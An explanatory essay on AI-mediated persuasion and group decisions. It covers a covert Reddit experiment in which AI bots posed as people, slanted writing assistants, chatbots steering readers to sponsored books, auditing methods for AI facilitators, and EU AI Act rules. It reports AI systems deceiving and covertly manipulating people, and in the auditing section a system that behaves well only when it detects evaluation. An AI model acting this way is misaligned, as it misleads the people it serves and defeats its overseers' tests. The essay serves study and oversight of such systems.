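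The bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second AI searched users' old posts for clues to their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this search, in which the researchers falsely told the model that users had "provided informed consent".

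The researchers measured success in deltas, and tailored comments did best, with a success rate of 18 per cent. In their preliminary write-up, they concluded that AI could surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). They never published a full paper, so nobody can properly check this. In addition, deltas come from people who have asked for counterarguments, so the rate is weak evidence about people who haven't.

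The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had finished. The moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused. More than a month later, in April 2025, the moderators told the forum, and many users were furious.

The university first replied that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had advised the team in advance to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators also say that the researchers switched to tailored arguments without consulting the committee again. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based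 study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews.

In their defence, the researchers argued that people had to be unaware, because real manipulators wouldn't announce themselves. They also said that a member of the team had checked every comment for harm.

Critics could accept that the question was important but deny that its importance entitled the researchers to use people who hadn't agreed to help. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so people must know about the risks even when they are low. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, denied that the risks were low. Others pointed out that the researchers had alternatives. AI had already been more persuasive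 than most people in laboratory experiments with volunteers, and the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole, including people who never received a bot's reply, and useful findings about persuasion would not undo that harm. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

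### Suggestions that change the writer

An AI can push a view without arguing for it or pretending to be anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, GPT-3 suggested how to continue.

Before each suggestion, the software gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for other participants, why it is bad. At first, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers fixed this by repeating the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

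People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for its side. Their own opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. Laziness doesn't fully explain the slant in their posts, because people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side.

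Few people noticed the slant. Only 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed with the assistant said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, and only 10 per cent of those who probably agreed with it said so. The slant was deliberately strong and the topic fairly mild, so the experiment is better evidence of what such a tool can do than of what ordinary ones do.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study with 2,582 people, found the same pattern on more contentious questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect. The same suggestions changed attitudes more when the assistant offered them during writing than when people simply read them. People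 seem to be influenced partly by having put the view into their own text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this can happen to careful people. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant had offered. If every household in the village drafted its comments with the drilling company's assistant, each comment could be sincere and the discussion could still favor the well from the start.

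### Mediating and persuading

A persuader starts with an outcome in mind. A mediator should be indifferent among the outcomes the group might choose, except as far as the members themselves care about them. One way to express the difference is to give each option *x* a score,

(the members' average rating of *x*) + *k* × (the operator's gain from *x*).

For a mediator, *k* is 0. The larger *k* is, the more the system works for its operator. Suppose the company gains 1 unit from the well and nothing from the other two options, and the households, if fully informed, would rate the three options as follows.

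| | Members' rating, out of 10 | Score if *k* = 0 | Score if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Pump | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Well | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

A mediator would help the households choose the tank, while the company's system would favour the well. If the households had rated the well at 4, a *k* of 1 wouldn't have been enough to change the outcome. A small bias therefore changes only close decisions, where the result looks reasonable and nobody has much reason to be suspicious. Across hundreds of villages, the company could sell many more wells without ever getting an absurd one approved.

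An indifferent mediator can still point out that a nearby well dried up last year, even though this weakens the case for a well, as long as it would be just as quick to mention a leaking tank. It can also insist that everyone gets a turn.

Few of the systems tested so far fully meet this standard. Not agreeing is also an outcome a group might choose, so a system that selects for approval, like the Habermas Machine, isn't indifferent to every outcome. Neither is a planner trained to raise cooperation. Favouring an outcome did little harm in the colour game, where the players all wanted the result the bots were working towards. It becomes a problem when the operator wants something the members don't.

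### How the operator's goal gets in

The operator can build its interest into the **objective**, the measure it uses to train or choose the system. The drilling company could reward its facilitator for selling wells, but rewarding quick decisions might be nearly as effective. If most villagers already know about wells and have never seen a large tank, this reward will favour wells, even though anyone who inspected it would find only a preference for speed.

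An operator can also use the **prompt**, the written instructions a language model receives before a conversation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, show how much a prompt can do. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so on average these suited readers no better than the rest. An adviser who cared only about the readers would have led them to a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

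| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias and identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score, in which anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

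The chatbots rarely needed to lie. They praised the sponsored books, but the sales technique most closely linked to success was adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing them without enthusiasm. The models chose when to use these techniques, so the link may not be causal. Still, a facilitator could easily describe the pump and the tank in the same way, using only true caveats.

Labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The results are compatible with a drop of up to 12 percentage points, so labels may help a little. But people who see which books are sponsored still aren't told that the chatbot is underselling the others.

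The operator can also choose the **topic**. If the company's facilitator opens the meeting by asking where the well should go, the villagers may have an open, well-informed discussion in which nobody mentions a tank. The company that built the underlying model has similar power over everyone who uses the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

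### Why a neutral role hides it

People are wary of a salesman because they know what he wants, but they are likely to take a mediator's statement that "most of you seem to be leaning towards the well" as news about their neighbours. If members have given their views in private, only the mediator can check whether the statement is true.

Users may notice a crude slant. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) cites a popular chatbot that told users it was "instructed by my creators" to accept a claim of "white genocide". A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of who wrote them, but users could see that something was wrong. A facilitator that gives the tank two sentences and the well five in its summary would attract much less attention. A villager who noticed couldn't tell whether it was deliberate, since summaries can steer a group by accident.

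People's later satisfaction wouldn't reveal the slant either. Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 in place of their book. Only about a third kept the book, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

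These experiments all tested people on their own. In a village meeting, someone who likes tanks can speak up, which might undo much of the facilitator's influence. Or the facilitator might shift each person's view slightly, and they would then reassure one another. An experiment with a secretly slanted facilitator could settle this, but the researchers would need volunteers who had agreed in advance that they might be deceived.

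### Don't human chairs have the same power?

A human chair can also set the agenda and cut off inconvenient speakers, and a human mediator may hope for more work from a company that hires mediators often. If the village's usual chair is related to someone at the drilling company, even a slightly biased AI could be an improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion in general: its effect on how well informed people are depends on what it replaces.

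This is a good reason not to demand perfect neutrality from machines alone. But an operator can do things with an AI that would be hard to do with people. To get a thousand human chairs to favour wells, the company would have to approach each one, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI, it could change one line of a prompt that only a few employees see. An AI can also hold a separate, well-informed conversation with every household on the same evening, which a human chair can't do.

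The AI is easier to check than the chair, whose motives nobody can read. Someone with access to the system could read the AI's prompt and run the same meeting again with the options swapped. Whether the company has to allow this is partly a legal question.

The village could also remove the conflict of interest by hiring the facilitator itself, approving its instructions and letting any household add an option. The drilling company could still openly send its own AI to argue for wells. The households would then know that the AI represented the company, but they might still trust it more than they should, judging by the readers who chose sponsored books that were clearly labelled.

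## How could an AI mediator be audited?

A household that suspects the drilling company's facilitator of favouring wells can't find out by watching its own meeting, because it has no other result to compare with. An auditor can run many meetings, change one thing at a time and compare the results. No agreed procedure for this exists yet, but researchers have tried several parts of one.

| Stage | Check | Tried or proposed? |
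|---|---|---|
| Before use | Publish the objective, prompt, model and operator | Partly tried, in research papers |
| Before use | Ask whether people would accept the method if they understood it | Proposed |
| Testing | Compare decisions with and without the mediator | Tried |
| Testing | Swap which side holds which view | Proposed |
| Testing | Vary the order of speakers | Partly tried, with written opinions |
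| Testing | Measure minority weight and speaking shares | Tried |
| Afterwards | Explain everything and ask again for consent | Tried in some experiments |
| Afterwards | Keep logs | Tried in experiments |
| Afterwards | Allow exit and appeal | Mostly proposed |

### Before anyone uses it

The operator should start by publishing the mediator's objective, its prompt, the AI model it runs on and who pays for it, because each can reveal something the others don't. Suppose a mediator steers villagers towards building wells. The prompt would expose an instruction to favour wells, but not a training reward for quick decisions that had the same effect. If villagers knew who paid for the mediator, they could find out whether that funder profits from wells, even if the prompt shows no bias.

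Operators could fairly object that people who read the prompt can exploit it. If households know that the facilitator gives extra time to anyone who objects twice, some will object twice to get it. Instead of publishing the full prompt, the operator could give it to the auditor and publish a plain summary and a digital fingerprint of the full text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The auditor could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the village got the same prompt that passed the tests.

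The auditor should also describe the mediator's method to people like its intended users and ask whether they would accept it. The description needs to cover both what the mediator does and its purpose.

Even when a method is popular, at least one household will often reject it. If each of ten households has a 95 per cent chance of accepting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is only about 60 per cent. The operator therefore needs a plan for when a household refuses.

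### Swapping the sides

The cheapest tests need no new participants. Suppose an auditor has the transcript of a meeting where six households preferred a well and four preferred a tank. She gives it to the facilitator and asks for a summary. Then she swaps the well and the tank throughout the transcript, fixes any facts that no longer make sense, and asks for a new summary. These invented results show what she might find.

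| | Words about the well | Words about the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Six households prefer the well | 60 | 40 |
| Six households prefer the tank | 52 | 48 |

The majority's choice gets 54 words on average and the minority's gets 46, which may be reasonable. But the well gets 56 words on average and the tank gets 44, and the number of supporters can't explain that gap because each option had majority support once. Wells might take more words to explain, so the auditor should also read the summaries and try other pairs of options. She would need to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. She should also count caveats, since caveats were the persuasive e-book chatbots' most successful sales technique.

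She can test the order of speakers in a similar way. Ten people can speak in more than 3.6 million orders, so she would have to try a random sample of them. This works best with opinions that people wrote separately, because in a live discussion people reply to one another, and shuffling their messages would produce nonsense.

For a system like the Habermas Machine, the auditor can measure how much weight the minority's views receive, as its designers did. She can also check whether the model that predicts members' rankings is equally accurate for everyone, as Tessler and colleagues argue it should be. Suppose it correctly predicts which of two statements a member prefers 80 per cent of the time for native English speakers, but 60 per cent of the time for everyone else. If one member in five isn't a native speaker, its overall accuracy is 76 per cent, which hides the gap. Tessler and colleagues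 suggest that the system could ask a member to clarify her views when its estimate of them is uncertain.

An operator can't assume that a newer model will pass the tests that the old one passed. In the original Habermas Machine research, a fairly small, dated model trained on participants' rankings predicted those rankings better than a large, ready-made one. The operator should therefore repeat the tests after any change of model or prompt.

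Zaghouani proposes removing one opinion and regenerating the text to see whether that opinion had made any difference. Zaghouani acknowledges that determined participants might game the system, and that researchers still need to check its scores against people's own judgements of fair representation.

The mediator might also behave better during a test than in a real meeting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Auditors should make their tests look like ordinary use and compare the results with records of real meetings.

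### How many people does a test need?

These tests show what a mediator writes, but not whether it changes anyone's decision. To find that out, the auditor has to randomly assign some groups to meet with the mediator and others to meet without it.

Parisi and colleagues calculated in advance how many groups they would need to detect a change in agreement. Each of their groups tried every condition, so they could compare a group with itself. For that design,

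groups = ((*z* for significance + *z* for power) / effect size)².

The two *z* values come from the normal curve. The first depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers will accept, and the second on the chance they want of detecting a real effect. The effect size is the average difference between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups.

To allow for the second study's two comparisons, one for each style of facilitator, the researchers halved the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which gives a *z* of 2.241. They wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.19, which gives a *z* of 0.842. The calculation is

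((2.241 + 0.842) / 0.19)² = 263.3,

so they needed 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265, but had to drop a whole group if one member left. Only 225 groups finished, which lowered the chance of detecting an effect of that size to about 73 per cent.

That is a small shortfall, but the calculation was for agreement. Parisi and colleagues didn't plan the sample size for their analysis of steering, which needs many more people. Suppose the share that people give to an option has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an invented figure, and an auditor wants to detect a shift of 5 points. If different people take part in each condition,

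people per condition = 2 × (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × (spread / shift)².

For one option and the usual 5 per cent risk, this is 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (20/5)², or about 250.

If she tests nine options, she has to divide the 5 per cent risk by nine, which raises the first *z* to 2.773 and the number of people to about 420.

This still assumes that everyone answers independently, which people who have just talked to one another don't. If the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.7, she has to multiply the sample by

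1 + (3 − 1) × 0.7 = 2.4.

| What the auditor tests | People per condition |
|---|---|
| One option, independent answers | about 250 |
| Nine options, independent answers | about 420 |
| Nine options, groups of three with correlated answers | about 1,000 |

A thousand people make about 335 groups, whereas about 75 groups considered each charity in each condition of the charity experiment. With these invented figures, that experiment would have needed about 1,000 groups in total instead of 225.

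At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, an hour-long test with 1,000 people in each of two conditions would cost $30,000 in wages. The auditor could reduce this cost by recording people's preferences before the discussion. If groups' average preferences before and after the discussion have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier averages cuts the required sample by 36 per cent, to about 640 people per condition.

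Knowing who operates the facilitator would also help. If a drilling company owns it, the auditor could decide in advance to test only whether it favours wells. Even with correlated answers, she would then need about 600 people per condition instead of 1,000. But she might miss an accidental bias towards pumps.

### What a small pilot can't rule out

An operator might instead run a pilot comparing 20 groups of three that use the facilitator with 20 groups that don't. With the same invented spread and correlation, the pilot would have only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point shift in one option. Even if the measured difference were zero, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. The operator could truthfully report "no significant steering" even if the facilitator moved 5 per cent of every village's budget towards wells.

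Auditors should report the largest shift their results can't rule out. With 1,000 people per condition and no observed difference, that would be just under 4 percentage points, even after correcting for comparisons across nine options. Such an audit could rule out a shift of 5 points but not one of 3. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people.

An average can also stay the same when a facilitator shifts groups in opposite directions. A facilitator that always strengthens the initial majority might push one village toward the well and the next toward the tank. Auditors could detect this by comparing how often the option that started with less support wins with and without the facilitator.

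Parisi and colleagues didn't include human facilitators, partly because few organisations would pay a professional to run a five-minute discussion. But if a village already has a human chair, auditors should compare the AI with the chair as well.

### Why satisfaction scores aren't enough

Asking people whether they liked the mediator is much cheaper than running an experiment, but it can't reveal steering they didn't notice. In the earlier invented example, the shift was 5 points and the spread was 20. If choices follow a normal curve, someone who saw only one person's final choice could correctly guess whether a facilitator had influenced it at most about 55 per cent of the time.

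In the charity experiment, people preferred having a facilitator although it didn't significantly raise agreement and may have shifted money away from one cause. Parisi and colleagues suggest that some of this preference may come from novelty. They also point out that developers often use people's preferences to train and choose models, which rewards facilitators that feel helpful.

They recommend evaluating agreement, the decisions, the conversation and people's perceptions separately. For the conversation, they would measure whose ideas the others take up as well as who speaks. If three people send five messages each but the facilitator's summaries mention only two of the people, the speaking shares are equal even though the summaries leave one person out.

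Satisfaction surveys are still useful. They can reveal that people felt singled out or pressured, which a comparison of decisions would miss.

### Can AI score the discussion?

Reading hundreds of transcripts takes a long time, so auditors will want AI to help. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann (2026) and three co-authors tested several language models on this kind of work, then used the model that best balanced accuracy and computing demands to score 64,223 German comments on X about climate change. They looked for rational argument and civility, as well as emotion and storytelling, which are harder to detect because people often express them indirectly. They conclude that language models can identify these reliably.

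Including emotion and stories makes the scoring fairer. In the data, public speakers were mostly civil and rational, while other users joked more, expressed more negative emotion and engaged more with one another. An auditor who counted only civility and rational argument could give a higher score to a facilitator that led villagers to speak more like politicians.

Rare features are especially hard to measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments contain a personal story. An AI that finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 65 comments, 49 of them by mistake. If a facilitator then encourages people to tell stories and the true number doubles to 40, the AI will flag 80 comments, so the doubling will look like a rise of less than a quarter.

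An auditor should score the discussions with a different model from the mediator's, to avoid having a model score its own work, a problem that arose with the chatbot that prepared people for discussions. The auditor should also have people score a random sample of discussions from each condition without knowing which condition each came from. A high score still wouldn't prove that the mediator was neutral, because people can have a polite, thoughtful discussion of a one-sided list of options.

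### Logs, exit and appeal

After the meeting, the operator should explain what the mediator did and why, including anything it withheld from people. The operator should then ask each person again whether she consents to the use of what she said. In an experiment, someone who refuses can have her data deleted, as the researchers in Toulouse offered, but it is harder to undo her part in a group decision.

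One workable rule would be to repeat the vote whenever withdrawals could have changed the result. If a council voted 5–4 for the well and one of the five withdraws their support on learning who paid for the facilitator, the council should vote again. If ten households voted 8–2, one withdrawal wouldn't change the result. But the person who withdrew may have persuaded others, who should also hear the explanation before the decision becomes final.

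People need a way to opt out of the mediation without losing their say. A household that doesn't want to talk to the facilitator could send its views straight to the village meeting, where everyone would see them in full. Before any digging starts, anyone who thinks the facilitator misrepresented her should be able to appeal to a person who doesn't run it and has no stake in the outcome.

An appeal is hard to judge without a log. The operator should keep every message, including private ones, along with the model version and prompt that produced it and the reason for each intervention. Parisi and colleagues' questioning facilitator already sorted its interventions by trigger. The most common trigger, with 636 cases, was agreement that came too early or without reasons. An auditor could use such records to check whether the drilling company's facilitator labels agreement "premature" more often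 when villagers are leaning towards the tank.

These logs would contain neighbours' frank opinions of one another's ideas, so the operator should remove names where possible and delete the logs once the time for appeals has passed.

The log should also show when the mediator changes roles. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) had 12 students in Taiwan act out a scripted disagreement with the help of a mediator called Spritz. When Spritz detected tension, it asked each member privately for their reasons and then gave the group an anonymous summary. The students saw it as neutral and wanted future versions to advise and challenge them too, but doubted that such a mediator could stay neutral. The study was small and scripted, so it offers design ideas but doesn't test whether mediation works.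 Still, it would be sensible for a mediator to announce when it stops summarising and starts advising, and for auditors to test each role separately.

### Who should commission the audit?

The drilling company has an obvious reason to choose a lenient auditor. A council that buys a facilitator might have a reason too, if it wants a quick agreement or a particular one. Parisi and colleagues warn that a facilitator's behaviour could shift towards satisfying the organisers instead of the group.

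The people who will have to live with the decision should therefore choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject one. In the Israeli–Palestinian peacebuilding project, representatives of both sides reviewed the questions and the results. Similarly, a village could have one supporter of each option help design the tests. People outside the group who could lose money, like the charities in the experiment, may also need a representative.

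Ten households putting $10 each towards a well can't pay for a $30,000 audit. But if a thousand villages use the same version of the facilitator, one audit costs $30 per village. The operator could pay this into a fund it doesn't control. Each village would still need its own logs and appeals, because a facilitator that passes a test of its average behavior can still run an unfair meeting.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, made those audits and the platforms' own risk assessments the starting point for checking AI systems built into such platforms. This arrangement could cover a facilitator inside a major social network, but not one that a company lends to a village.

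### Does European law require disclosure?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is usually the company that developed the system or offers it under its own name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this rule, although only the EU's Court of Justice can do so bindingly. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". Sam, the invented neighbour, would clearly break the rule.

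Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect it. Those with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, but the extra time didn't apply to the rule on identifying chatbots. Providers that break the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

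The Commission expects more of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating contracts. They must disclose whom they are acting for, as well as that they are AI. If the drilling company's facilitator counts as an agent, the villagers should learn the company's name, but they still wouldn't necessarily learn that its goal was to sell wells.

Several mediators seem to fall outside the rule on direct interaction altogether.

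| Mediator | Must people learn that it is AI? |
|---|---|
| Live facilitator, or a language model posing as a member | Yes |
| Bot that follows a short fixed rule, as in the colour game | Probably not, as it may be too simple to count as AI |
| Planner that recommends links | Probably not, because the Commission excludes recommender systems |
| Assistant that completes people's sentences | Probably not, because the Commission excludes auto-completion |
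| Tool that rewords a message | The receiver needn't be told if a person sends it |
| AI report on a public consultation | Not under this rule, though a published report may need a label |
| System developed and used only for scientific research | No, but research ethics rules still apply |

The label on a published report comes from another part of Article 50, which covers AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The label isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

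These gaps matter because a mediator can influence people without holding a conversation. The slanted writing assistant changed people's opinions while most of them noticed nothing wrong. A similar product might not have to identify itself under this rule.

### When does European law ban manipulation?

Article 5 of the Act bans some manipulative AI, whether or not the operator discloses it. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

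1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers influence on groups as well as individuals, and the harm can fall on someone outside the group. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. The techniques that can count include "misdirection", which the Commission describes as drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. A summary that buries the farmer's warning might qualify.

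The ban's harm condition leaves out much of what this kind of mediator might do. The false neighbour left every household $20 better off, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to him, although what he did was manipulation by all the main philosophical accounts. A facilitator that cost a charity $65 would also fall far below the threshold. One that hid evidence of poisoned water could well meet it. For cases in between, a regulator would have to decide whether small losses in thousands of villages add up to significant harm.

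The Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the penalties are so high. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, but without logs or a comparison between groups, a villager would struggle to show that the facilitator had changed the decision.

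Some mediators could also face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include keeping logs and allowing human oversight. The high-risk list covers some AI used in alternative dispute resolution, and AI intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

### Research ethics and mediators' codes

When the AI Act exempts a research system, participants have to rely on research ethics rules and other laws, such as data protection law. The ethics rules sometimes allow deception. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. The experiment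 on Reddit would have had difficulty meeting this standard, since users heard about it more than a month after it ended.

Mediators' codes contain no similar exception for a mediator who expects to learn something useful. The Model Standards used in the United States also require a mediator to disclose any interest that could reasonably raise a question about her impartiality, so she would have to disclose being paid by a drilling company. The stricter approach makes sense because people in a mediation have to live with the settlement, whereas people in an experiment can usually take their payment and go home.

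An audit needs rules for both research and mediation. During testing, volunteers could agree to take part knowing that some facilitators might be secretly biased, provided that an ethics committee approves the plan and the volunteers are told the truth afterwards. When a village is making a real decision, the operator should follow the mediators' standard and disclose its interest before anyone takes part.

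Professional codes bind people who belong to a professional body or mediate for a court, and a software company may do neither. A village could instead write the duties into its contract with the operator. The contract could require the operator to disclose its interests, keep logs and tell the village before changing the prompt. It could also let the village cancel without penalty if the operator breaks any of these promises.
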